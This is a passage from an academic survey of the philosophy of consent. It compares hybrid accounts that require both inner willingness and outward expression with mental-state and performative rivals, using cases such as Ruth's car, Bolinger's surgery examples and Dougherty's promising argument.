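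This rescues the uptake requirement, but it means that on Wednesday evening nobody can know whether Bill has wronged Sally, because the answer depends on whether a spam filter deletes her message. Renzo denies that people can give or revoke consent to past conduct, because recipients could then never be sure whether they had consent. Bill faces a milder form of the same uncertainty, although it comes from his reading an old email rather than from Sally's changing her mind.

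Tadros also argues that an uptake requirement reduces people's control over what others owe them, since their best efforts to consent may fail. Dougherty concedes this, but argues that the requirement weakens only people's ability to make sure that they are consenting, and leaves intact their ability to make sure that they are not. In practice, people can usually repeat themselves until the other person understands. His hunch is that the loss of control is therefore small, but he admits that he could not justify this hunch to someone who felt differently.

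Tadros argues against requiring evidence with the case of Brenda, who tells Ahmed that she consents to sex, in a language she wrongly thinks he understands. They never have sex. Tadros finds it powerfully counterintuitive to deny that she has consented, and suggests that both of them have an interest in her having done so. Dougherty doubts that the value of a permission can show that it exists. On his view, Brenda and Ahmed can value that she wanted him and tried to tell him so. He suggests that only a moral philosopher would care whether an encounter that never took place was permissible.

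Tadros argues that consent requires an attempt to communicate because duties work by constraining people's reasoning about what to do. To release someone from a duty, one must intend to change their reasoning, which is impossible without communication, and nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. On this view, a person who believes in telepathy can consent by trying to send a thought, but someone who knows that she cannot reach the other person cannot consent.

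Dougherty offers a counterexample based on Ferzan. Suppose Ferzan sees someone about to cross her lawn, cannot contact them, and decides it is all right with her. Since she sincerely believes that consent is a decision, she is trying to consent without trying to communicate. Renzo's example of a father at a security camera is similar. Renzo grants that it may be incoherent to consent while intending to keep it secret, but a person can form the attitude without intending to hide it.

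Another reading of Tadros's argument is that people should be able to find out what their duties are. Dougherty thinks this counts against secret consent, but it counts just as much against failed attempts. Ahmed cannot act on a sentence he does not understand, just as he cannot act on a thought Brenda keeps to herself. If consent must be expressed so that people can discover their duties, this favours requiring evidence or uptake. If control matters instead, a private decision gives the consent-giver more of it than an attempt does. The attempt requirement is therefore hard to defend as a compromise, though it has the modest merit of requiring something outward that the consent-giver can do alone.

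### The connection

Suppose Ruth is happy for Daniel to take her car. He calls out from the front door to ask, just as she says "yes, go ahead" to her sister on the phone. Or suppose she signs a form in Finnish, which she cannot read. She thinks it is for a parking permit, but it authorises Daniel to drive her car. In both cases she is willing and produces words or a signature that would normally convey willingness. A hybrid account that had only the first two conditions, and counted any conventional sign as an expression, would imply that she consents.

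The third condition rules out this conclusion. Ruth would have said the same words to her sister and signed the same form even if she had objected to Daniel's taking the car, so he can't learn her decision from either. The result is odd, because Daniel reasonably and correctly believes that Ruth is willing, yet he takes the car without her consent. A hybrid theorist can add that the wrong is slight or that he deserves no blame, but can't call the two yeses consent without giving up the requirement that the expression convey the attitude.

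A hybrid account requires more than a causal link between inner willingness and outward behaviour. Manson describes a woman who wants a suitor to kiss her hand and has inwardly given up any objection. She notices a wealthier suitor watching and says, "No, you may not", meaning to explain later. The first suitor kisses her hand anyway, and Manson concludes that he wrongs her. Now suppose that her eagerness shows in her face. Her willingness causes the look, which is good evidence of that willingness, but the suitor still should not act on it after an explicit refusal. This is a reason not to count all behaviour that is evidence of willingness as an expression of it. The consent-giver has to act in order to convey the attitude, or at least recognise what they are doing as an answer.

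Schnüriger reports that mental-state theorists appeal to the opposite mistake, in which a willing person who is not fluent in the language accidentally uses words that suggest refusal. This person meant to convey willingness, so they consent on a hybrid account if an attempt to express it is enough, but not if the account requires evidence or uptake.

The attitude and the expression also have to concern the same act. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of an owner who lends a friend her summer house and adds, "Please, bring your dog!" The owner thinks the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. On Dougherty's view, her permission covers the Labrador even if she privately intended to exclude Labradors, because public meaning overrides private intention. A hybrid theorist could agree about the simple mistake by saying that the owner's attitude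 was towards her friend's dog, whatever its breed. The private exclusion is harder to handle, because if consent requires both willingness and its expression, it should extend only to acts that fall under both, and the friend who brings a Labrador does so without consent.

### Renzo's alternative

Renzo keeps the requirement of an attitude but places the second requirement on the recipient. On his account, full-blooded consent requires that the consent-giver has waived the claim and that the recipient is tracking whether they have, ready to hold back if they have not. Communication makes tracking easier but is not necessary, since partners, siblings and friends can sometimes tell that the other has agreed before either tries to say so.

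Renzo illustrates this with an imagined device that detects waivers. Everyone is connected to one whether they like it or not, so nobody communicates by wearing it. When its light goes on, that is a sign of a waiver, just as sweating is a sign of being hot. In his view, a recipient who is watching for the sign needs nothing more.

An informed guess about what someone would want is not enough for full consent. Renzo borrows a case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver in which a hurricane threatens the porch of Katya's neighbour, who is abroad and cannot contact her. Katya can infer that he would want her to enter his property and brace the porch. Renzo thinks she may well be permitted to do so but lacks his full-blooded consent, because she would draw the same inference even if he had decided against it on a whim. He maintains this even if such guesses would prove more accurate in the long run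 than relying on signs. He argues that respecting a person's autonomy means responding to the decision they actually made.

Renzo calls consent defective when the attitude is present but the recipient is not tracking it, as when the father silently waives his claim to the money. The son violates no claim to the money by taking it, but he may still owe an apology or an explanation. Mental-state theorists can say he owes this because he is culpable. Renzo replies that the son might need the money to prevent a tragedy, in which case he would still owe an explanation without being culpable. He compares the father with a general who orders a charge because his enraged soldiers are about to charge anyway, so that the order binds them but does not guide them.

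Renzo sets a two-part standard for ideal consent, but he denies that he is simply combining the two standard views, since signs on his account only inform the recipient. His verdicts on the two disputed car cases support him, because a hybrid theorist finds no consent in either, and so no permission, while Renzo thinks Daniel has permission in both. When Ruth is willing but silent, Renzo finds defective consent, which is enough to lift Daniel's duty. When she insincerely says yes, he holds that she has no claim against Daniel's taking the car, because people who deliberately mislead others about their willingness forfeit the claim that their consent would have protected.

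His account also makes the quality of Ruth's consent depend on how conscientious Daniel is, which she can't control. She loses less control than under an uptake requirement, because she can still release him from the duty by herself.

### Whether the hybrid is a distinct account

Critics and allies classify Dougherty's view differently. In his 2015 article, he held that consent always requires public behaviour and also requires communication when the stakes are high, partly because he thinks consent works like promising. Alexander and colleagues read him as requiring both an attitude and its communication, and Bolinger lists him as a hybrid theorist. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) calls the same view performative, but defines performative consent as publicly communicating one's assent, a state of mind.

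Dougherty's statements suggest that the inner element he has in mind is less demanding than willingness. In the reply to Tadros, he wants the consent-giver to have an intention because otherwise people could consent by accident, which he calls an unwelcome result. He gives "a decision to give consent" as an example of the attitude that might accompany the behaviour. Woodard reports that by the time of *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty holds that a person consents by deliberately indicating that they release someone from a duty, or by making a request or invitation, whether or not the other person understands. On this view, Ruth's insincere yes appears to count as consent.

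Woodard thinks this later position is unstable. On Dougherty's account, nobody can consent by accident, but people can be mistaken about what they have consented to, as the owner of the summer house was about the dog. Woodard asks why control should matter to whether someone consents but not to what they consent to. According to her, Dougherty admits that allowing accidental consent would make the view more unified, but he finds it implausible that someone could justify sex by appealing to another person's negligent behaviour.

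Tadros is equally hard to classify. Dougherty classes his view as mental because it implies that the woman who believes in telepathy consents without any outward behaviour. Bolinger calls it a hybrid, and Renzo groups it with the behavioural views. Bolinger's doubt about the boundary between hybrid and performative accounts also applies to other writers. She notes that if an intention to communicate permission is enough, David Owens and Emily Sherwin, whom she discusses among the act-centred theorists, count as hybrid theorists too. She credits Alexander with the same observation, although he treats performative accounts and accounts that require "a mental state plus a signification thereof" as separate positions and rejects both.

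Whether a hybrid account differs from a performative one depends on what M is. If M is an intention to give permission, Schnüriger is right that the hybrid adds little, since it is a performative account with its mental element made explicit. If M is acquiescence or a waiver, the two accounts differ on Ruth's insincere yes, so the hybrid is a distinct position.

The stricter hybrid is also less popular than the usual lists suggest. A person can have the intention Dougherty requires, or make the attempt Tadros requires, while privately objecting. Malm's formula can be read either way, and Archard's description of consent as an act rather than a state of mind suggests a performative view. Defenders of the stricter hybrid have to explain why someone who deliberately gives permission, knowing what the words mean and under no pressure, must also be willing in order to consent.

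## Why require both? The arguments for each condition

The stricter hybrid account claims that people consent only if they are willing and express it. Each condition needs its own argument, and few writers defend both. Manson thinks consent has a mental element but rejects hybrid accounts. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the need for the inner attitude in order to show that nothing else is necessary. Most arguments for requiring expression leave open whether the consent-giver must also be privately willing.

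### A power that people use as they choose

In *Permissive consent*, Manson starts from the observation that the power to consent is discretionary. Ruth may lend Daniel her car on a whim, for selfish reasons or against her own interests, and she chooses who may take it and what for. The argument runs as follows:

1. The holder of the power to consent decides whether to use it, for whom and for what.
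2. Using such a power takes a decision to use it.
3. A decision is a mental act.
4. So consent requires a mental act.

Another of Manson's examples supports the second premise. A colonel types the message "attack now" and accidentally sends it. His troops think they have an order, and nobody can blame them for acting on it, but he has not given one. Manson adds that people plausibly have the power to consent because their choices matter. A surgeon who operates without asking fails to respect the patient as someone capable of deciding what happens to her. If the power exists to respect people's choices, it is hard to see what purpose a permission they did not choose would serve.

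The conclusion is too weak to support a stricter hybrid theory, because Ruth also makes a decision when she insincerely says yes in front of her friends. To deny that she consents, a hybrid theorist has to add that the necessary decision is about the drive itself, and nothing in the four steps supports this.

One way to support the willingness condition is to ask what the power to consent is for. The philosopher David Owens holds that consent serves our interest in controlling whether other people's conduct wrongs us, as distinct from controlling what they do. Renzo accepts that this is one of its functions. Someone may offer a friend the use of a car as a sign of affection, and the offer expresses that affection even if the friend never drives the car. If this were the only function, Ruth's insincere yes would be a fairly ordinary use of the power, since she too cares about giving permission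 and not about the drive. But Renzo argues that consent also serves our interest in getting others to behave in certain ways. Ruth wants her car to stay at home, and requiring willingness would protect that interest. However, it would do so by shielding her from the result of something she knowingly did, to Daniel's detriment.

Hurd argues from autonomy that consent requires a mental element. She holds that consent matters because it expresses autonomy, and that autonomy lies in the ability to change rights and duties at will. She concludes that consent is an exercise of the will, which she takes to be a mental state. Räty (2024), in *The Value of Uptake*, points out that the last step does not follow, because outward behaviour can express autonomy too. Ferzan supplies the missing support by arguing that we respect autonomy best if the choice alone is enough for consent. A hybrid theorist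 cannot use Ferzan's argument, because it makes expression unnecessary. Without it, Hurd's argument supports only the claim that behaviour has to be deliberate to express autonomy.

### The same gesture three times

Manson also supports the mental element with his three versions of the hand-kissing case. In PERMISSION, the woman nods and offers her hand freely and knowingly. In THREAT, she makes the same gestures to save her life, and in IMPERSONATION, she makes them because she mistakes the man for her lover.

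The same gesture gives permission in only one of the cases, so it cannot be enough by itself. Manson grants that the contrast could be explained in several ways, but finds it plausible that the woman really waives her objection only in PERMISSION.

The difficulty is that her freedom and knowledge also change from case to case. The table adds Ruth's insincere yes, where both stay the same.

| Case | Outward yes | Free | Informed | Willing | Permission |
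|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERMISSION | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| THREAT | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| IMPERSONATION | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Ruth's insincere yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

In THREAT, the woman may well have the attitude. She prefers a kiss to death, which is enough for acquiescence as Westen defines it. Alexander considers acquiescence too weak because, as Ferzan reports his view, people can acquiesce in conduct that they object to but know they cannot stop. On Alexander's own account, whether the woman has the attitude depends on whether she gives up her objection or keeps it and submits, and the description of the case fits either.

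IMPERSONATION better supports the attitude condition. Willingness is always for a particular person to do a particular thing, and the woman is willing for her lover to kiss her hand, not for a stranger to. But she is also willing for the man in front of her to kiss it, and he is the stranger. Which description matters depends on which mistakes undermine consent, and the knowledge condition is meant to settle that.

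Part of the disagreement is verbal. In Westen's terms, the woman consents factually in three cases but prescriptively in only one. In a University of Oxford podcast (2026), Ferzan still calls using "consent" in both senses a common mistake. Dougherty prefers to call consent absent when someone doesn't try to give it and invalid when they try but fail, though he thinks the choice of labels makes no substantive difference. In his terms, THREAT and IMPERSONATION seem to be cases of invalid consent, because the woman does try to let the man kiss her hand.

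A performative theorist can therefore accept all three verdicts. A promise made at gunpoint does not bind, even if the speaker says the words deliberately and intends the gunman to rely on them. Permission may likewise depend on the conditions under which someone gives it, without depending on whether they are privately willing.

The cases do show that the woman's mind matters in some way. The threat makes a difference only because she believes it. Had she not heard it, and been happy to offer her hand, the same nod would have given permission. But a difference in her beliefs and her reasons for nodding does not by itself amount to a difference in willingness. To isolate willingness, we need a case where someone says yes freely and knowingly while privately objecting. In Manson's own case of this kind, an employee insincerely lets her boss ride a motorcycle, and Manson thinks the boss has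 permission.

### The argument from promising

The best-known argument for expression comes from Dougherty's article *Yes Means Yes* (2015), which compares consent with promising. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, and Philosophical Disquisitions both reconstruct it. In outline:

1. Promising and consenting are counterparts, since a promise creates a duty and consent removes one.
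2. Promises can do their work only if people can hold each other to account, which takes a common belief about whether anyone promised.
3. Communication is the only reliable way to produce that common belief.
4. Consent, too, can do its work only if people can hold each other to account.
5. So consent, like promising, requires public behaviour, and usually communication.

Two people have a common belief when both hold it and each believes the other does. A promise to look after a neighbour's cat lets the neighbour go on holiday, but only if both know about it. Consent likewise allows people to be intimate, to operate on one another and to share their belongings. If Ruth and Daniel have no common belief about whether she agreed to lend him the car, she will find it hard to confront him for taking it.

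To support the first premise, Smith lists three features that the two kinds of duty share. The person owed the duty can release whoever owes it. Anyone who violates the duty wrongs that person in particular, and then owes them an apology or some other remedy.

Dougherty also gives an example, which Philosophical Disquisitions quotes. Paula agrees that Tim can use her car while she is away, and Tim agrees to water her plants. It would be odd if he had to communicate his promise but she could give permission without communicating it. In a second version, Paula writes to tell Tim that he can stay in her house and that she will stock the fridge. It would be equally odd if her permission existed before she started writing but her promise did not.

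Dougherty's argument moves from what consent usually needs to what it always needs. Philosophical Disquisitions observes that common knowledge can arise without communication. If someone always looks after a neighbour's cat when the neighbour goes away, both may come to believe that there is a duty to do it. Custom is less certain than an explicit promise, but this shows only that communication is more reliable. A practice can depend on people usually communicating even if an occasional silent consent still counts. Dougherty's premises therefore more clearly support a norm of communicating consent than a definition of consent that requires communication.

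Renzo questions the comparison between consent and promising. Many people think that a promise binds only once the other person has accepted it, whereas consent needs no acceptance. That difference might explain why promising requires communication and consent does not.

In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander and colleagues accept Dougherty's view that promises require communication but deny that consent does. They argue that a promise obligates the person who makes it, while consent only makes something permissible. If promises require communication because they create obligations, that reason does not apply to consent.

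Smith objects that this explanation does not fit their other views. They hold that releasing someone from a promise also requires communication, but that people can give and withdraw consent silently.

| Act | Creates a duty for someone | Requires communication, according to Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Making a promise | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing someone from a promise | No | Yes |
| Giving consent | No | No |
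| Withdrawing consent | Yes | No |

Creating a duty is not what makes communication necessary, since the middle and last columns differ in two of the four rows. Releasing someone from a promise is especially awkward for mental-state theorists because, like consent, it lifts a duty. They could answer that two people make a promise together, so one of them cannot silently undo it, whereas Ruth had her rights over her car before Daniel asked. That explanation differs from the one about obligations, but it isn't obviously worse.

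Smith also objects that consent does create an obligation, because Ruth may no longer complain when Daniel takes the car. This objection is less persuasive, because her loss of a complaint seems to be the same change as his release from a duty, described from her side.

### Hidden attitudes and other people's reasons

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gives a shorter argument in his 2003 book *Consent to Sexual Relations*, which Manson quotes. Consent changes the recipient's reasons for acting, and Wertheimer finds it hard to see how the consent-giver's mental state could do this by itself. He concludes that changing those reasons requires some outward token of consent.

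The argument is ambiguous about what it means to change someone's reasons. If Ruth silently decides that Daniel may take her car, he has no new grounds for believing that he may. But a fact can count for or against an action even if the person acting doesn't know it, as a gas leak counts against lighting a match. A mental-state theorist can hold that Ruth's decision changes Daniel's reasons in this sense, and that telling him is a practical matter. Manson compares this to the case of a patient who wants an operation. She has to tell the surgeon that she consents, or the surgeon won't operate, but on the mental-state account it is her decision that removes the objection to operating.

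Manson's own example shows that a private change of mind can alter what people owe each other. A remark might wrong a woman because it deeply offends her religious convictions. If she loses those convictions and tells nobody, the same remark no longer wrongs her. Manson thinks consent is different because it is the exercise of a power over others, and he builds his own theory on that difference. Wertheimer's argument needs some explanation of this kind.

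### Shared understanding

Healey bases his argument for public consent on the value of people's relationships. He contrasts this with what he calls the Gate Opener Model, on which consent mainly serves to give people control over whether others may enter the areas of life that are theirs to govern. To show that control is not all that matters, he imagines a married woman, Mary, who can at will raise a barrier that stops her husband, Ted, from touching her. She can also decide whether his touching her would wrong her. Mary has complete control, but Ted does not think that he needs her consent, and so something is seriously wrong with the marriage.

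Healey locates the problem in how Ted deliberates. A good relationship depends partly on people giving each other's decisions the right weight, and partly on both of them knowing that they do. Friends who always behaved well but constantly suspected each other's motives would have a poor friendship. In a milder example, Carla wants to borrow a treasured book that Dan's mother gave him. Dan could lock it away, or silently waive his objection, but it still matters that Carla asks, because asking lets both of them understand that she treats his decision as settling the question.

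Healey concludes that an act of consent must meet a publicity condition, which means that both people must be able to observe it and both must know that they can. He compares it to a traffic light. Two people who can both see the light, and know this about each other, can follow it and make sense of what the other does. He does not require them to reach a shared understanding. He limits his claim to some contexts, chiefly friendships and sexual relationships, and allows that it may suit arm's-length commercial dealings less well.

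He considers the objection that Ted's fault is a lack of respect, which is a separate matter from consent. He replies that Ted can avoid disrespecting Mary only by letting her consent guide him, so the interest in avoiding disrespect must help to shape the norms of consent. This is a good reason to think the interest is relevant, but it doesn't establish the publicity condition. Suppose Mary says yes aloud and Ted, who would have gone ahead anyway, pays no attention. Her consent is fully public, but his fault is unchanged. The example seems to be more about what recipients should do than about what consent-givers have to do, which brings it close to Renzo's demand that the recipient track the consent-giver's decision.

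Healey's reasoning is also awkward for a hybrid theorist to rely on. He declines to make consent depend on an actual shared understanding because that would involve beliefs the other person cannot observe, and private willingness is just as hard to observe.

### Sam and Sue

Alexander and colleagues test the expression requirement on a case that Dougherty reproduces in his 2019 reply, *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*. Sue wants to have sex with Sam, but she fears that he will lose interest in a lasting relationship if she shows it, so she resists. He has sex with her anyway, and she is delighted. They maintain that Sam did not wrong her. But if he thought there was a significant risk that she was not consenting, they say, he acted culpably, and it may be appropriate to punish him for attempted sexual assault.

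Sue's resistance makes this verdict hard to accept. Their other case is less troubling. Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim he is not welcome, but Jim comes anyway. If Jane has consented to his being there, consent does not have to reach the recipient. Dougherty answers that Jane expressed her decision publicly, to Ken, and adds that he has never required communication when the stakes are low. The case is a problem for accounts that require uptake, but not for every account that requires expression.

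Alexander and colleagues have a further argument that depends less on intuitions about Sue. Suppose Sam correctly believes that she is willing. If the law defined consent as an attitude plus its communication, he would still be knowingly acting without consent, because he would know that she had not communicated her willingness. Tony, who has sex with Teresa knowing that she is unwilling and has not indicated otherwise, also knowingly acts without consent. The two-part definition therefore seems to make Sam as culpable as Tony, which is hard to believe.

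Dougherty removes the distraction of Sue's resistance by switching to a shy and inexperienced couple, Sid and Sara. Each is willing if the other is, but neither tries to show it, and Sid assumes that Sara would refuse if she objected. Dougherty accepts that on his view they have sex without consent. He denies that what Sid does is as bad as what Tony does, because sex without consent is much worse when it is also against the person's will. The criminal law could leave Sid unpunished, as it does most people who break promises, or it could punish him for a lesser offence.

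Smith adds that Dougherty requires a mental element as well, so Tony acts without either element and Sam without only one. A hybrid theorist can say the same, but the number of missing elements doesn't fully explain how blameworthy someone is. One element is missing both when Ruth insincerely says yes and when she is silent but willing without Daniel knowing it, yet he is much more to blame for taking the car in the second case. A hybrid theorist therefore also needs to explain what each element contributes.

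Dougherty concedes that if Sid's offence is the lesser one, the most serious sexual offences involve a lack of willingness, not merely a lack of expression. He adds that two slogans a university might use in the same campaign, that consent is affirmative consent and that sex without consent is rape, together imply that Sid raped Sara. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has to give up one of the slogans. For a hybrid theorist it has to be the second, because hybrid theorists agree that Sara did not consent.

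The objection that an expression requirement treats Sid and Tony alike fails, because wrongs can differ in degree. But this does not show that Sid wrongs Sara at all. Dougherty acknowledges that how bad an act is and whether it is permissible are separate questions, and that mental-state theorists dispute his answer to the second.

### The lawn mower and the scarf

Alexander also argues from property, in a passage that Dougherty quotes. Jane is tired of her lawn mower and leaves it in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it. Alexander argues that Jim is not a thief, because the mower no longer belongs to Jane. She often leaves it there, so Jim may think that she still wants it. If he does, he has attempted theft, but he still has not taken anyone's property. Alexander concludes that abandonment is essentially a mental state, which outward acts can only signify, and that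 the same is true of consent. Ferzan's argument about the unwanted bicycle follows the same pattern.

Dougherty disputes the premise about abandonment with a case of his own. Ian messages Harriet to say she left her scarf at his party. She decides it isn't worth the trip and resolves to abandon the scarf, but does not reply. Later she decides she was being lazy and asks when she can collect it. Dougherty thinks she is claiming her own scarf, not asking for a gift. If her earlier decision had been enough to abandon it, the scarf would no longer have been hers to claim. He suggests that people abandon things through their behaviour as a whole, which can include failing to claim something for long enough.

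The scarf example also bears on Ferzan's appeal to autonomy. Harriet has more control in one respect when abandonment requires behaviour, because she would lose the chance to reconsider if a private decision were final. She loses the ability to give up the scarf by thought alone, but Dougherty considers that loss trivial, since Ian has the scarf and she need only leave it with him.

This is a good objection to the analogy, but a weaker one to the mental-state account of consent. Abandonment is final, whereas people can usually withdraw consent. If Ruth silently decides that Daniel may take her car, then changes her mind before he reaches it, a mental-state theorist can say that Daniel's duty not to take it lapsed and then returned. Ruth keeps the freedom to reconsider that Harriet would have lost.

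Dougherty also rejects Ferzan's explanation that the law requires an act of relinquishment only to provide evidence. He thinks it simpler to conclude that the act is part of abandonment itself. He suspects that the rules of abandonment are largely conventional, since they have to settle complicated questions about land, goods and efficiency. Rights over one's own body seem much less conventional. If so, we can learn little about sexual consent from abandonment.

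Dougherty's caution also applies to other examples about property. He raises the possibility that no single account is right for every kind of consent and every society. A landowner may have to look up a statute to learn whether strangers need her express permission to cross her fields. Our conclusions about Ruth's car may therefore depend partly on local custom, and may not apply to surgery or sex.

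Renzo thinks both analogies assume what they are meant to prove. Dougherty chooses a power that requires communication, and Alexander and Ferzan choose one that, in their view, does not. Ferzan's appeal to autonomy cannot decide between the analogies, because she grounds the power to promise in autonomy too.

### From two necessary conditions to a definition

If both arguments succeed, willingness and its expression are each necessary for consent. A definition of consent also requires that the two together be sufficient, which does not follow. Similarly, many legal systems require a will to be signed and witnessed, but a signed and witnessed will is still invalid if the person who made it was not of sound mind.

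Consent requires more than an inner attitude and an outward expression, including that the person giving it be free, informed and competent, and that the expression convey the attitude.

Räty proposes another condition, that the recipient accept the permission. Suppose Robbie has been dating Fernanda for a few months, and he offers her a key to his apartment and tells her to come and go as she pleases. In that setting the permission would also change their relationship, and Räty argues that one person cannot make such a change alone. On this view, Fernanda does not have the permission until she accepts it, even though Robbie is willing and has told her so. One could instead say that she already has the permission, and that only using it would bring them closer. Räty's view is more convincing about a married couple who have promised to be monogamous. If one of them announces that the other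 may now see other people, it is doubtful that this alone makes the marriage open. A loan like Ruth's of her car does not usually change a relationship in this way, so the argument does not apply to most everyday consent.

Apart from such cases, the least controversial part of a hybrid account is the claim that willingness and expression together are enough for consent. If Ruth is willing and tells Daniel so, she consents on every account in the debate, provided that she is free, informed and competent. Mental-state theorists hold that W implies C, and performative theorists hold that E implies C. Either claim entails that W and E together imply C. A hybrid theorist can accept this conclusion but not either side's reason for it, because each reason makes one of the two conditions unnecessary.

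## Objections to joining the two conditions

A hybrid account protects the consent-giver by requiring both willingness and expression, but it also means the recipient can be wrong about either one. Bolinger objects that recipients can never check the consent-giver's attitude. Keiser objects that people sometimes have permission even though nobody has expressed anything. Manson, in *Permissive consent*, rejects the idea that a speaker who gives consent in words is reporting something they have already done in private.

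### Arnold and Beth

Bolinger starts from the common beliefs that people consent only by exercising their own agency and that others can tell whether they have done so. Bystanders, as well as recipients, need to know whether someone has consented. If Daniel takes Ruth's car, her neighbours have some reason to help her get it back unless she consented. The two beliefs conflict if exercising agency requires a private attitude, because nobody else can observe one.

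Bolinger imagines a world where people have no power to consent, and surgery wrongs a patient unless he stably and autonomously desires it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he doesn't strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth would like to help, but people often misjudge what they want, and Arnold might discover partway through that he doesn't want the operation. He might also be lying. In either case Beth would seriously wrong him and owe him compensation, even if nobody could blame her. Since she wrongs no one by declining, she may reasonably do so, and Arnold goes without his operation.

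Consent solves Arnold's problem because it lets him take over the risk that he is mistaken about his desires. Once he consents, Beth does not wrong him by operating, even if he was mistaken. But if consent requires a particular attitude, Arnold could sign a form and say that he understands the risks without having that attitude. Beth would again risk wronging him by operating, and might again decline. Telling her that she would be blameless is not enough, because a conscientious surgeon wants to avoid wronging her patients as well as blame.

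Bolinger calls Beth's predicament normative opacity, meaning that she cannot track the facts that determine her own duties. The argument applies to any hybrid account, even one that requires only an intention to give permission, as well as to mental-state accounts and the many performative accounts that require such an intention. Requiring expression as well does not help Beth, because she already has Arnold's signature.

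A hybrid theorist can reply that the comparison exaggerates Beth's risk. In the world without consent, she has to worry that Arnold has misjudged his own desires. But if the attitude required for consent is a decision to waive his objection, he may still have made that decision even if he later discovers that he never wanted the operation. Beth still has to worry that he is insincere or has misspoken, but these problems are much less common than being wrong about what one wants.

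Every account of consent includes conditions that recipients may be unable to observe, because consent has to be free. In one case, Susan's boyfriend secretly forced her to seem willing to a stranger, who could not have known. Bolinger discusses threats from the recipient, not from a third party. If she holds that Susan's behaviour gave the stranger permission, she has to deny that he wronged Susan, which is hard to believe. If she holds that it did not, then the stranger, like Beth, could not tell that he lacked permission. Protecting people from coercion therefore seems to require accepting some uncertainty for recipients, and a hybrid theorist can argue that we should accept a little more to protect people from acts they privately object to.

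### Two ways to consent

Bolinger's own solution resembles the usual view of promising. A person who says "I promise" insincerely has still promised, since otherwise nobody could safely rely on a promise. She proposes that A consents to B's doing X if either:

1. A satisfies the correct core account of consent, whichever that is; or
2. A communicates having done so, and does not cancel the communication.

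On this disjunctive account of consent, B receives permission under the second clause only if B's best evidence does not undermine the message. A usually satisfies both clauses. When Arnold signs insincerely, he satisfies only the second, but that is enough to give Beth permission.

Bolinger does not choose between the mental-state, performative and hybrid accounts for her first clause. Let W be inner willingness and E be outward expression. With a mental-state account in the first clause, A consents if W or E. With a hybrid account, A consents if (W and E) or E, which is logically equivalent to E alone. A hybrid theorist who accepts the second clause therefore gives up the willingness condition almost completely. Willingness could still matter only for expressions that the second clause does not cover, such as an improvised gesture with no settled meaning.

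Not every apparent yes falls within that clause, because Bolinger places two constraints on the behaviour that can communicate consent:

- **Publicity.** Most members of the community know that the behaviour communicates consent, and reasonably expect other members to know it.
- **Burdens.** Everyone in the community can generally avoid the behaviour without undue cost.

Suppose someone tells a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car for the weekend. Everybody knows what this means, and it is easy to avoid saying. Bolinger argues that the speaker has no complaint on finding the car gone, even if they spoke absent-mindedly and did not mean to give permission, because the speaker was responsible for not putting the flatmate in a situation that looked exactly like one in which the speaker had consented.

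The burdens constraint becomes stricter as more is at stake. It depends on what people would have to give up over a lifetime to avoid sending the signal by mistake, so it is easier to accidentally lend a car than to accidentally agree to surgery. If a community treated a lack of resistance as consent to sex, the convention would fail the constraint however many people believed in it, because resisting can be dangerous. A threat undermines the signal because the person who makes it knows that compliance is poor evidence of willingness, and has also made refusal too burdensome.

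Bolinger's account has a less comfortable result for Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this places a bid there. On this account, the auctioneer has permission to record her bid unless he can see that she does not know the convention. Bolinger argues that visitors can learn the local rules, say that they don't know them, or stay away, and that exempting them would make the signal unreliable for everyone else.

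That seems acceptable for a bid, which an auctioneer can cancel. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives a harder case. Daria asks Ezra whether she may kiss him, and he says yes because he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. According to the article, his answer is not even a token of consent. Bolinger could agree if Ezra could not reasonably have been expected to know what he was answering. But if he misheard through carelessness, her account seems to imply that he consented to the kiss, unless Daria could tell that he had misunderstood. A hybrid theorist can say that he did not consent because he was not willing.

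### The form that nobody signed

Bolinger uses a case called Mix-up to limit her account. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form that a patient appears to have signed, and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mistake, and the patient neither signed the form nor agrees to the surgery. The doctor has excellent evidence of consent and would be blameless if she operated, but Bolinger holds that the doctor would still wrong the patient and owe compensation.

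She explains this by distinguishing reasonable errors from rational ones. She calls a recipient's error reasonable when the consent-giver causes it by sending a public and avoidable signal. An error is merely rational when it rests on good evidence but the consent-giver did nothing to produce that evidence. The consent-giver therefore bears the burden of the flatmate's error, which is reasonable, while the doctor bears the burden of her own, which is only rational.

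This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it weakens the argument from opacity. The doctor cannot tell the mistaken form from a genuine one, just as Beth cannot tell whether a signature is sincere. If consent had to remove such risks altogether, Bolinger's account would fail too. The two patients differ because Arnold misled Beth, whereas the patient in Mix-up misled nobody. The argument therefore supports protecting recipients from errors that consent-givers cause, and a hybrid theorist can provide that protection without counting an insincere signature as consent.

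A hybrid theorist can use Renzo's principle of forfeiture to reassure Beth. On this principle, people who lie about their willingness lose their claim, because otherwise they could turn an honest recipient into a wrongdoer simply by lying. Arnold has therefore either consented sincerely or forfeited his claim by lying. Beth has permission either way, so she doesn't need to know which is true.

Honest mistakes are harder to cover with forfeiture. Renzo thinks forfeiture extends to at least some cases in which people mislead others unintentionally. The absent-minded car owner is a plausible candidate, and Ezra is a less plausible one. Treating these cases differently seems right, but to do so the hybrid theorist needs a theory of forfeiture, which may closely resemble Bolinger's two constraints.

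Bolinger anticipates a related move by theorists who keep the word "consent" for an inner state and locate the source of permission elsewhere. She finds it troubling that someone could then receive a consent-based permission without anyone having consented. She also objects to theories that offer recipients only an excuse. Consent gives a person deciding what to do a reason to think an act permissible, and the prospect of an excuse does not. Forfeiture avoids this second objection because it gives Beth a real permission. The first objection is partly about words, but it points to a real drawback for the hybrid theorist. Once forfeiture is available, the willingness condition no longer determines whether Daniel may drive off after Ruth's insincere yes, only whether he does so by her consent or because she has lost her right to object.

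### Fair transactions

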